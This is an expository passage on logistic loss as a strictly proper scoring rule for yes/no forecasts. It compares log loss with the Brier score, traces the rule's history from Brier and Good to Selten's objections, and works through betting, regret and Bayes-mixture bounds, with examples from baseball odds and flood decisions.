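# Logistic Loss as a Scoring Rule for Sequential Probability Forecasts

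## Forecasting yes/no events and scoring the forecasts

Logistic loss, also called log loss, scores probability forecasts of events that either happen or do not, such as rain tomorrow or a home win. If the forecaster gave the event probability p, the loss is −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. A smaller loss is better. Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts world events, ranks its users with a logarithmic score, while its rival Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score (defined below), as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Developers minimise the same loss, extended from two outcomes to many, when they train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment.

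The setting is a game played in rounds. In each round the learner, who may be a person or a program, states a probability p between 0 and 1. The learner then sees the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and incurs the loss. In many versions the learner also sees side information x, such as today's air pressure, before forecasting. The learner may use everything from earlier rounds in any way.

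### One loss on two scales

A single formula covers both outcomes:

ℓ(p, y) = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Since y is 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A forecast of 1/2 has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 nats if the event happens and 2.303 nats if it doesn't.

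Many machine-learning papers express the loss in terms of the logit (or log-odds) of the forecast, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit of 1/2 is 0, the logit of 0.9 is 2.197 and the logit of 0.1 is −2.197. A logit can be any real number, which suits a model such as logistic regression, whose raw output is a weighted sum of inputs that can fall outside the range 0 to 1. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit back into a probability.

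Substituting p = σ(z) gives a loss of −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−z)) when the event happens and, because 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), a loss of −ln(1 − p) = ln(1 + e^z) when it doesn't. If the outcomes are labeled s = +1 and s = −1 instead of 1 and 0, both losses can be written as ln(1 + e^(−sz)). Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, and most work on online learning use this form. It gives the same loss as the original formulas for every forecast. For example, if p = 0.9 and the event happens, e^(−z) is 1/9 and the loss is ln(1 + 1/9) ≈ 0.105, which equals −ln 0.9. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, call the ±1 version only "superficially" different from the general loss for many classes.

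### Honest forecasts and the cost of departing from them

Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability q, and reports p. The expected loss, by the forecaster's own lights, is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one, p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition with the sign reversed, so that higher scores are better. Both conventions are in use, so it is worth checking which one each paper uses before comparing their scores.

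Some natural-looking scoring rules are improper, such as the absolute error |p − y|. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42 when reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 when reporting 1, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain. Choe and Ramdas (2023) give absolute error as their example of an improper rule in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*. They also mention the zero-one score, which only records whether the forecast fell on the right side of one half. It is proper but not strictly proper, because with a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same expected score.

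For log loss, one derivative settles the matter:

L′(p) = −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The denominator is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as p − q. The expected loss therefore falls until p reaches q and then rises, so its only minimum is at p = q and log loss is strictly proper. (If q = 1, L(p) = −ln p, which is smallest at p = 1; the case q = 0 is symmetric.) The slope of every differentiable proper loss has this form, p − q times a weight that depends only on p (Reid and Williamson, 2009, *Composite Binary Losses*).

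Another common score for these forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). If the event has probability q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is smallest only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper, like log loss.

Dishonesty, or plain error, has an exact price under log loss. Even a forecaster who knows q pays L(q) on average, a quantity that information theorists call the entropy of the event. Subtracting it from L(p) leaves

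L(p) − L(q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. Forecasting 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 costs an extra 0.154 nats a round on average, and forecasting 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 costs an extra 0.116. The corresponding excess for the Brier score is (p − q)², the same in both directions.

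Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives a logistic loss of 0.3567 nats if the event happens and 1.2040 if it doesn't, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3567 + 0.3 × 1.2040 = 0.611. Reporting 0.9 instead lowers the loss to 0.1054 if the event happens but raises it to 2.3026 if it doesn't. The expected loss is then 0.765, which is 0.154 higher. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

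Multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant changes neither its properness nor the ranking of forecasters, so the raw sizes of two different losses are not comparable, and 0.154 against 0.04 does not show that log loss is four times as strict. We can, however, compare how each loss treats errors at different probabilities. The discussion in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) notes that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between forecasts and the log score on relative ones. Suppose one forecaster says 0.501 when the true probability is 0.51, and another says 0.001 when it is 0.01. Both are off by 0.009, and the Brier excess is 0.000081 for each. The log-loss excess is about 0.00016 nats for the first and 0.0141 for the second, nearly ninety times as much. For someone who insures against earthquakes, the second error is surely more serious, because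 it understates the risk by a factor of ten.

### The size of the penalty and the curvature of the loss

The two losses part company most visibly when an event happens that the forecaster had all but ruled out.

| Forecast for an event that then happens | Log loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.9801 |
| 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.998 |
| 0.000001 | 13.816 | 0.999998 |

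Each tenfold reduction in the probability given to the outcome that occurs adds 2.303 nats to the log loss, which has no upper bound. The Brier score is at most 1, and it barely changes when that probability falls from one in a hundred to one in a million.

A forecast of p = 0 has infinite log loss if the event happens. Some of the usual ways of correcting forecasts afterwards don't fix this. A common one replaces the forecast's logit z with a + bz, choosing a and b to minimise the log loss on past data. But a forecast of 0 has a logit of minus infinity, so it stays at 0 whatever a and b are, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) points out. A long good record doesn't help either, because one infinite loss makes the total infinite. *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* (Vovk, 2015) gives infinite losses as an important reason for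 the Brier score's popularity in machine learning. Strong prediction algorithms often had infinite average log loss on large test sets, and people thought that unfair. Vovk nevertheless recommends log loss.

How sharply the loss bends matters as much as how high it goes, and the answer depends on the scale. In the probability, for an event that happens, the first derivative of −ln p is −1/p and the second is 1/p². That is 4 at p = 0.5, 100 at p = 0.1 and a million at p = 0.001, so the curvature has no upper limit either. (For an event that doesn't happen, replace p by 1 − p.)

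In the logit the picture is much calmer. The slope of ln(1 + e^(−z)) is σ(z) − 1, and the slope of the other branch, ln(1 + e^z), is σ(z). These differ by a constant, so both branches have the same second derivative:

σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)² ≤ 1/4.

The curvature in z reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at z = 0, a forecast of one half, and approaches zero as the forecast becomes more extreme. At p = 0.001 it is 0.001, whereas the curvature in the probability was a million. The loss can still be large. If an event forecast at one in a million happens, z = −13.8 and the loss is 13.8 nats. As z becomes more negative, the loss for an event that happens keeps growing without limit, but its graph is practically a straight line with slope −1. Kakade and Ng's *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms* (2004) relies on the same kind of bound on the curvature, but uses the looser value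 of 1.

Because the second derivative is never negative, log loss is also convex in the logit, so a fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one. The Brier score is not convex in the logit. When the event happens, it is concave wherever p is below 1/3, and at p = 0.001 its slope in the logit is only about −0.002, compared with −0.999 for log loss. A program that learns by following the slope would therefore get almost no correction from the Brier score on the forecasts that are most wrong.

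### Experts, regret and the adversary

A total loss means little by itself, since some sequences of events are hard for everybody. The theory of sequential forecasting therefore compares the learner with a set of experts. An expert is any fixed forecasting rule. It may be as simple as "always say 0.5", or it may use the side information: in online logistic regression each possible vector of weights θ is one expert, and its forecast is σ(θ·x). The learner's regret after n rounds is

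(sum of the learner's losses) − (sum of the losses of the best expert),

where "best" means best on the outcomes that actually occurred, chosen with hindsight.

Choe and Ramdas list the probabilities of a Washington Nationals win implied by betting odds for each game of baseball's 2019 World Series. As an example, we can treat these probabilities as the learner's forecasts and a constant 0.5 as the only expert's forecast.

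| Game | Forecast from the odds | Nationals won? | Log loss | Running total, odds | Running total, always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.349 | yes | 1.053 | 1.053 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.377 | yes | 0.976 | 2.028 | 1.386 |
| 3 | 0.410 | no | 0.528 | 2.556 | 2.079 |
| 4 | 0.507 | no | 0.707 | 3.263 | 2.773 |
| 5 | 0.337 | no | 0.411 | 3.674 | 3.466 |
| 6 | 0.374 | yes | 0.983 | 4.658 | 4.159 |
| 7 | 0.431 | yes | 0.842 | 5.499 | 4.852 |

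The odds end with a regret of 0.647 nats against the rule that forecasts 1/2 for every game. If the experts are all the constant forecasts, the best of them is 4/7, the Nationals' actual share of wins. Its total loss is 4.780, which raises the regret to 0.719, though nobody could have picked 4/7 before the last game. Regret is relative to a class of experts, and adding experts to the class can only raise the regret or leave it unchanged. Regret over seven games doesn't show that the odds were poor forecasts, since the Nationals kept winning as underdogs. Choe and Ramdas found that the odds had a better average Brier score than FiveThirtyEight's published forecasts over 25,165 major-league games from 2010 to 2019.

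Regret depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas the argument for properness averaged over a belief q. Theorists can therefore drop every assumption about where the outcomes come from, and usually do. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, let each outcome depend in any way on the whole history and on the forecast the learner has just made. The outcomes could even come from an adversary who hears p and then picks the y that does the most harm. Results proved in this setting also hold for ordinary events such as weather and ball games.

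No learner can guarantee a small total loss against this adversary, because the adversary picks whichever outcome the learner thought less likely, making the loss at least ln 2 in every round. A learner who always forecasts 0.5 has a loss of exactly ln 2 per round, but its regret can still be large. If the event happens in each of 100 rounds, this learner's total loss is 69.3 nats, while that of the expert that always forecast 0.99 is 1.0.

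## Why the logarithmic score was adopted, 1950 to 1998

By 1950 weather forecasters had argued for half a century over how to check their forecasts, and much of the trouble was hedging. A forecaster who knows the scoring rule may forecast whatever scores well instead of what seems likely. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He proposed asking for probabilities and adding up the squared errors over all the categories of weather. With two categories, rain and no rain, the sum is 2(p − y)², which is twice the Brier score as defined above and runs from 0 to 2.

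Brier tried the score on ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts had an average score of 0.19. Forecasting 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, the best possible for a constant forecast, and forecasting 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. Some colleagues disliked the score at first. Brier attributed this partly to disillusionment, because the results showed how seldom anyone could forecast rain with confidence. But according to *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988), the score had become one of the most widely used checks on rain probabilities, and the US National Weather Service used a slightly modified version.

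### Good's fee

In *Rational Decisions* (1952), the British statistician I. J. Good considered how a firm could pay a consultant to estimate the chance of some event so that the consultant had every reason to state an honest estimate. He proposed a fee that rises with the logarithm of the probability the consultant had given to what then happened. Tan and Zhang (2021), in *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification*, credit the logarithmic rule to Good's paper.

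Suppose the firm pays a fee of a + b ln p, where b is positive and p is the probability the consultant gave to the actual outcome. This is log loss with the sign reversed, scaled by b, plus a constant, so an honest report has the highest expected fee. Since ln p is never above zero, the consultant can earn money only if a is positive. If a = b ln 2, a consultant who says 0.5 earns nothing whatever happens, while one who says 0.9 earns 0.588b if the event happens and owes 1.609b if it doesn't.

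The incentive works only if the consultant's reward is proportional to the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that a bonus for passing a threshold, or a prize for the winner alone, brings back hedging. While leading a football prediction tournament at the University of York's mathematics department with a few games to go, MacKay replaced the calculated probabilities for those games with more cautious ones to protect the lead. A consultant who values the thousandth pound less than the first also has some reason to misreport probabilities. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found that in many situations this risk aversion distorts reports least under the logarithmic rule, though the distortion is fairly small under all three.

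Good's fee would encourage honest forecasts equally well if it used squared error instead of the logarithm. Part of the reason for using the logarithm is that it turns products into sums. Independent pieces of evidence each multiply the odds on a hypothesis, so their effects on its log-odds add. Good (1950) had already built an account of evidence on the log-odds, which he called "plausibility", in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*.

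The same arithmetic measures surprise. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* explains this with a guessing game. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1024, and you ask whether it is above 512. Either answer doubles the probability you give to the true number, and each doubling counts as one bit of information. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/4 and it rains, that probability rises to 1, which is two doublings, so the forecaster learns 2 bits. If it stays dry, the probability of no rain rises from 3/4 to 1, and the forecaster learns 0.415 bits. These are the log losses of the two outcomes in bits, so log loss is how much the forecaster still had to learn from the event.

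### Betting and the growth of wealth

Log loss can also be read in money. MacKay's example is a bettor who plays the same game again and again. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the other side pays even money, doubling the stake on heads and keeping it on tails. The bettor stakes a fraction f of the bank on heads each time. The bank is then multiplied by 1 + f on heads and by 1 − f on tails, so its logarithm grows on average by

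0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per toss. This is largest at f = 2(0.6) − 1 = 0.2, where it equals 0.0201. Over 100 tosses the bank typically grows about seven and a half times. Staking 0.4 is already too much, since the growth rate is then −0.0024 and the bank slowly shrinks although the coin favours the bettor. Staking everything leads to bankruptcy at the first tail. Gamblers call the best choice Kelly betting, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. MacKay traces the idea back to Bernoulli.

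The link to forecasting appears when we divide probabilities. Even money implies a probability of 0.5 for heads. With f = 0.2 the bank is multiplied by 1.2 on heads, which is 0.6/0.5, and by 0.8 on tails, which is 0.4/0.5. In general, if the bookmaker's odds imply a probability b and the bettor believes p, Kelly betting multiplies the bank by p/b when the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − b) when it doesn't. Taking logarithms gives

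ln(bank after / bank before) = bookmaker's log loss − bettor's log loss.

The equation holds in every round and therefore for the whole run. The loss from a wrong belief is measured in the same unit. A Kelly bettor who believes the probability is 0.7 stakes 0.4 on the coin above. This bet lowers the growth rate by 0.0226, the KL divergence of a forecast of 0.7 from a true probability of 0.6.

Over the seven games of the 2019 World Series, the probabilities implied by the betting odds had a total log loss 0.647 nats higher than a forecast of 1/2 in every game. If we ignore the bookmaker's margin, someone who believed 1/2 throughout and bet accordingly would have finished with e^0.647 ≈ 1.91 times the starting bank. A forecast of 0 for something that happens has infinite log loss, which corresponds to a bettor losing the whole bank by staking it all on the other side.

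The argument is persuasive for someone who reinvests the whole bank and cares about its long-run growth. A bettor who wanted only the highest expected amount of money would stake everything on each toss of MacKay's coin, because that raises the expected bank by 20 per cent a toss, compared with 4 per cent for f = 0.2. After ten tosses, that bettor would have a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left. Most people would prefer Kelly's rule, but their reason would be their attitude to risk, which doesn't follow from honesty in forecasting.

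### A proper loss for every concave curve

In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy found what all honest scores have in common, in a short paper on the value of information. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had placed the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed the theory at length the same year.

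The idea needs only a graph. Fix a report p and plot its expected loss against the true probability q. The expected loss is q times the loss if the event happens plus 1 − q times the loss if it doesn't, so the graph is a straight line. Each possible report has its own line. Now let G(q) be the height of the lowest line at each q, that is, the smallest expected loss anyone can achieve when the true probability is q. The lowest envelope of a set of straight lines is always concave (it bends downwards). If the loss is proper, the line for report p is among the lowest at q = p and nowhere dips below G. It must therefore be the tangent to G at p, whose equation is G(p) + (q − p)G′(p). At q = 1 the line's height is the loss when the event happens, and at q = 0 it is the loss when it doesn't. Both cases fit in one formula:

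ℓ(p, y) = G(p) + (y − p)G′(p).

Conversely, any smooth concave G, put into the formula, yields a proper loss, because tangents to a concave curve never pass below it. If G is strictly concave, the loss is strictly proper. Painsky and Wornell (2018) state the result in nearly this form in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*.

For log loss, G is the entropy of a yes/no event, G(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Its slope is G′(p) = ln((1 − p)/p), which is minus the logit. If the event happens, the formula gives

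−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) − (1 − p) ln p = −ln p.

The same steps give −ln(1 − p) when y = 0. For the Brier score, G(p) = p(1 − p), with slope 1 − 2p. If the event happens, the loss is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − 2p) = (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the loss is p(1 − p) − p(1 − 2p) = p².

Since there are infinitely many concave curves, there are infinitely many proper losses, so properness alone cannot single out the logarithm. Requiring an infinite penalty when an event forecast at 0 happens doesn't single it out either. The boosting loss in the table below, named after a family of machine-learning algorithms, is also proper and has an infinite penalty, and it grows much faster than log loss as the forecast approaches 0. If an event forecast at 0.001 happens, the log loss is 6.9 and the boosting loss is 63.

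| Rule | G(p) | Loss if the event happens | Weight at threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | −ln p | 1/(c(1 − c)) |
| Brier score | p(1 − p) | (1 − p)² | 2 |
| Spherical score, with r(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 1 − r(p) | 1 − p/r(p) | 1/r(c)³ |
| Boosting loss | 4√(p(1 − p)) | 2√((1 − p)/p) | (c(1 − c))^(−3/2) |
| MacKay's earthquake score | −p ln p | −ln p − (1 − p) | 1/c |

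MacKay proposes the last rule, apart from a constant, for paying someone who forecasts earthquakes. When no earthquake comes, the loss is p, so a forecaster who says one in ten gives up a tenth of the usual payment for that round. If an earthquake strikes, that forecaster loses a further ln 10 ≈ 2.3, compared with 13.8 for a forecast of one in a million. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, find that in practice people nearly always use the Brier, logarithmic or spherical score, and that few researchers have studied the choice.

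### What the thresholds say about rare events

The last column of the table gives a practical basis for choosing. It comes from a 1989 result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which connects each proper loss to the decisions people might make with the forecasts.

Suppose a city engineer must decide whether to close a riverside road because of a possible flood. The loss is c if the engineer closes the road and no flood comes, 1 − c if the road stays open and a flood comes, and zero otherwise. If the flood has probability q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c for closing the road and q(1 − c) for leaving it open, so the engineer should close it when q is greater than c. A threshold of c = 0.01 means that a missed flood is 99 times as bad as a needless closure.

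The engineer acts on the forecast p. If the flood comes, the forecast has done harm only if p was at or below the threshold, and the harm is 1 − c. Different users have different thresholds, so we can give each threshold a weight w(c) and add up the harm over all of them. When the event happens the total is

ℓ(p, 1) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc,

and when it doesn't, the total is the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to p. Every smooth proper loss that is zero for a perfect forecast has this form, with w(c) = −G″(c). (By the tangent formula, the slope of ℓ(p, 1) is (1 − p)G″(p), and integrating back from p = 1 gives the expression above.)

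With the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the factor 1 − c cancels, and the integral of 1/c from p to 1 is −ln p, the log loss. With the constant weight 2, the integral of 2(1 − c) from p to 1 is (1 − p)², the Brier score.

For rare events the two weightings differ greatly. The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over the thresholds, so those below 0.01 have one per cent of the total. Log loss spreads it evenly over the logits of the thresholds, because dc/(c(1 − c)) is the change in the logit. Its total weight is 2.40 for thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 and 2.31 for those between 0.001 and 0.01, compared with 0.18 and 0.018 for the Brier score. If one forecaster says 0.001 and another says 0.01, their forecasts lead to different decisions only for users whose thresholds lie in between. Those users have a large weight under log loss and hardly any under the Brier score, so only log loss clearly separates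 the two forecasters when a flood occurs. The weights depend on the convention that the two costs add up to 1. If a missed flood always costs 1 instead, the weights become 1/c for log loss and 2(1 − c) for the Brier score, and low thresholds still count far more under log loss.

Log loss is therefore the better choice for forecasts used in insurance, evacuation or safety decisions. The Brier score is adequate for decisions such as whether to carry an umbrella, where the threshold is nearer the middle of the range. Judging forecasts by a single threshold would be worse than using either score. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) combined reports of 0.3 and 0.8 with various formulas and obtained probabilities from 0.55 to 0.86. At a threshold of 1/2, all of these probabilities lead to the same decision, but if the event happens, their log losses range from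 0.60 to 0.15.

### Scoring only the outcome that happened

A 1966 theorem settles the choice of loss in the logarithm's favour, but only for events with three or more possible outcomes. Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill were studying tests in which students assign probabilities to the possible answers. They asked which proper losses are local, meaning that the loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

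Suppose there are three outcomes with true probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, and the loss is f(x) when the outcome that occurs was given probability x. A forecast (x₁, x₂, x₃), whose entries add up to 1, has expected loss q₁f(x₁) + q₂f(x₂) + q₃f(x₃). If the honest forecast minimizes this, then moving a little probability from the third outcome to the first does not change the expected loss to first order, so q₁f′(q₁) = q₃f′(q₃). The same holds for the second outcome and the third. Since the q's can be any positive numbers that add up to 1, xf′(x) must have the same value for every x between 0 and 1. If the loss is also zero when the outcome that occurs was given probability 1, then f(x) = −k ln x for some positive k. McCutcheon proves this without assuming that f has a derivative.

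With only two outcomes, the theorem does not single out the logarithmic score. The probability of the outcome that occurred fixes the probability of the other, so every score that treats the two outcomes symmetrically is local. The Brier score, for instance, is (1 − x)², where x is the probability given to what happened. The condition on f becomes xf′(x) = (1 − x)f′(1 − x), which infinitely many functions satisfy. McCutcheon gives a proper two-outcome loss that jumps at 1/3 and 2/3. Written as a weighting over thresholds, it is the Brier score with an added point mass at each of those two values.

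With more than two outcomes, scores that aren't local can give odd results. MacKay imagines a match between Brazil and Ghana. One forecaster gives probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent to a Brazilian win, a draw and a loss, while another gives 55, 45 and 0. Brazil wins. The second forecaster gave the win a higher probability but gets a worse Brier score, 0.2025 against 0.19 (MacKay halves the sum of squares), because the remaining 45 per cent was all on one outcome. Under log loss the second forecaster does better, 0.598 to 0.693. Bickel likewise found that the quadratic and spherical rules rank forecasters poorly compared with the logarithmic rule.

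In McCutcheon's example, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a 1/3 chance of showing six and Beatrice thinks 1/2. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die, yet Beatrice gets the better quadratic score, 0.135 to 0.14, because of her opinion about the die. Statisticians who judge hypotheses by likelihood have a related reason for wanting a local score, which McCutcheon finds in a 1979 paper by José Bernardo. By Bayes' rule, data support one model over another according to the probabilities the two models gave to the data actually seen, and log loss ranks the models in the same order.

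The problem returns with a series of yes/no events, because the series is also a single event with many outcomes. McCutcheon considers two forecasters of rain in New York and Tokyo. The first gives 1/2 to each city and the second gives 1/3 and 4/5, and both regard the cities as independent. It rains in both. If we score each city separately and add the scores, the second forecaster has the better (lower) quadratic score, 0.484 to 0.5. If we score the two cities as one event with four outcomes, the first has the better score, 0.75 to 0.844. The log losses are 1.386 for the first and 1.322 for the second either way, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The same holds when the events are not independent, provided that each forecast takes account of the earlier outcomes. In a knockout tournament with 64 players, the log losses of the 63 match forecasts add up to the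 log loss of a forecast over all 2⁶³ possible brackets. This consistency is the only part of the locality argument that still applies to yes/no forecasts.

### Selten's objections and the replies

In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), the economist Reinhard Selten argued for the quadratic score as a way to compare theories that predict experimental results in probabilities. He set out four requirements. The order in which the outcomes are listed must not matter. Adding an outcome with probability zero must not change the score. An honest forecast must have a better expected score than any other forecast. Finally, the score must be neutral, meaning that the expected extra loss from forecasting p when the truth is q must equal the expected extra loss from forecasting q when the truth is p. Only the quadratic score satisfies all four, up to a change of scale.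 Log loss satisfies the first three but not neutrality.

Selten also objected that log loss is "hypersensitive". Two forecasts can be arbitrarily close, yet using one when the other is correct can add as much expected loss as we like. In practice this matters most for tiny probabilities. Selten thought theorists seldom have good reasons for specifying 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the choice can decide a comparison.

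Suppose theory A gives an unusual outcome a probability of 10⁻⁵ and theory B gives it 10⁻¹⁰. If the outcome occurs, A's log loss is 11.5 nats and B's is 23.0. Suppose also that B is the better theory of everything else in the experiment. For a common yes/no event whose true probability is 0.7, B's forecast is 0.7 and A's is 0.63. B's log loss on these events is lower by an average of 0.0108 nats a round, so B needs about 1,060 rounds to make up for the one unusual outcome. Under the Brier score, B's loss is lower by an average of 0.0049 a round, and its extra loss on the unusual outcome is 0.00002.

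McCutcheon replies that the penalty for a surprise must be weighed by how often the surprise happens. Suppose a coin toss can give heads, tails or "other", which includes landing on edge and has a true probability of 10⁻⁵. A forecaster who gives "other" a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ loses on average about 0.0001 extra nats per toss. Even a forecast of 10⁻⁵⁰ raises this only to 0.001, and the average becomes large only for forecasts so absurdly small that McCutcheon thinks they deserve the penalty. In the comparison of theories above, a surprise with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ happens about once in 100,000 rounds, and by then B has gained more than 1,000 nats on the common event.

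So the dispute depends on whether one of the theories is roughly right about the rare outcome. If A is, the better theory has the lower log loss in the long run, though a short experiment can mislead. In laboratory work, however, both theories may be wrong. If people produce the rare outcome one time in a hundred, B falls behind by 0.115 nats a round because of a number that whoever proposed it may never have thought about. Selten's objection is strong in that case.

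Log loss is infinite when an event given a probability of exactly zero occurs. Selten wrote that under log loss, giving zero probability to something extremely improbable is "an unforgivable sin". Shuford, Albert and Massengill had the same worry despite their own theorem, asking "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" McCutcheon defends the penalty by arguing that someone who really believed the probability was zero would accept any number of bets against the event and go on losing them. The infinite penalty is also easy to avoid, since an outcome forecast at one in a trillion has a log loss of only about 40 bits when it occurs.

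The neutrality objection does not depend on tiny probabilities. Suppose we know that one of two theories is right, but not which. One assigns an event probability 0.5 and the other assigns it 0.01. If the first is right, the second has an expected extra log loss of 1.614 nats a round. If the second is right, the first has only 0.637. Selten considered this unfair because the distance between the theories is the same in both cases. Under the Brier score, the extra loss is 0.2401 whichever theory is right. The betting interpretation suggests an answer. A bookmaker who quotes 1 per cent for an even chance loses far more to an informed bettor than one who quotes 50 per cent for a one-in-a-hundred chance, and the growth rates of the bettor's bank equal the two extra log losses. The asymmetry is a fault if we want a distance between theories, but not if we want to measure the harm that a wrong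 theory does.

McCutcheon replies differently, using neutrality to argue against the quadratic score. Events A and B are independent, with true probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. One forecaster says 1/2 for A and gives the true probability for B, while the other says 1/4 for B and gives the true probability for A. Each is off by 1/4 on one event, and neutrality implies that these errors are equally bad. But if we score the four joint outcomes, the first forecaster's expected quadratic score is 48/64 and the second's is 49/64, although neither has made any further mistake. A perfect forecaster would have 44/64. Under log loss, the two forecasters lose 0.131 and 0.144 nats more than a perfect forecaster, whether we score the events jointly or one at a time. Someone who always scores yes/no events one at a time, as weather offices do, will never see this discrepancy in the Brier score.

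## Adding up losses and mixing experts, 1981 to 1998

Under log loss, scoring a series of events one at a time gives the same total loss as scoring them as one large event. A series of forecasts is therefore equivalent to a single forecast of the whole sequence, and much of the theory of sequential forecasting follows from this.

### One probability for the whole sequence

Let g₁ be the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome of the first round, g₂ the same for the second round, and so on. Each g is p if the event happened and 1 − p if it didn't. The loss in round t is −ln gₜ, so the total after n rounds is

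−ln g₁ − ln g₂ − … − ln gₙ = −ln(g₁g₂⋯gₙ).

The product on the right is the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. The products for all 2ⁿ possible sequences add up to 1, as probabilities must. The two possible outcomes of the last round contribute the factors p and 1 − p, which add up to 1 whatever happened earlier, so the last round drops out of the sum, and the same step removes each earlier round in turn. Conversely, given any probability distribution P over sequences, dividing the probability of "the past, then the event" by the probability of the past gives a forecast for every round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi build their treatment of log loss on this correspondence in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006).

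The betting odds for the 2019 World Series gave the actual sequence of winners a probability of 0.349 × 0.377 × 0.590 × 0.493 × 0.663 × 0.374 × 0.431 = 0.00409. The total loss of 5.499 nats found earlier is −ln 0.00409. A forecast of 1/2 for every game gave the same sequence a probability of 1/128, or 0.00781.

Total log loss is also the length of a message. A code can describe a sequence of probability P in −log₂ P bits, rounded up to a whole number. A code based on the odds would take 8 bits to record the seven results, and one based on 1/2 would take 7. Arithmetic coding can build the message as the outcomes arrive, using only the one-step forecasts, so a good sequential forecaster is also a good data compressor. Regret, converted to bits, is the extra length compared with the best code in the class, which engineers call redundancy. Several results in this section come from work on compression.

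The British statistician Philip Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed sequential forecasting as a foundation for statistics and called the approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". We give a method the data one item at a time, have it forecast each item before seeing it, and judge it by those forecasts. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid adds that this judgment should depend only on the forecasts the method actually made, not on those it would have made had the outcomes been different. Total log loss meets this requirement. For example, we can compute it for the betting odds without knowing what odds the bookmakers would have offered if the Nationals had lost the first game.

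Dawid's slides describe two ways to turn a statistical model with an unknown parameter into a forecaster. A plug-in system estimates the parameter from the data so far and forecasts as if the estimate were correct. A Bayesian system averages the forecasts from all values of the parameter, giving more weight to values that have fitted the data better. Under log loss, the Bayesian system has a guarantee that the plug-in system lacks.

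### The Bayes mixture

Suppose a learner has N experts and gives each a prior weight π, with the weights adding up to 1. Each expert assigns some probability to the whole sequence y. The learner can simply assign the weighted average:

P(y) = π₁P₁(y) + π₂P₂(y) + … + π_N P_N(y).

None of these terms is negative, so P(y) is at least as large as any one of them. For any expert i, then, P(y) ≥ πᵢPᵢ(y). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

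learner's total loss ≤ expert i's total loss + ln(1/πᵢ).

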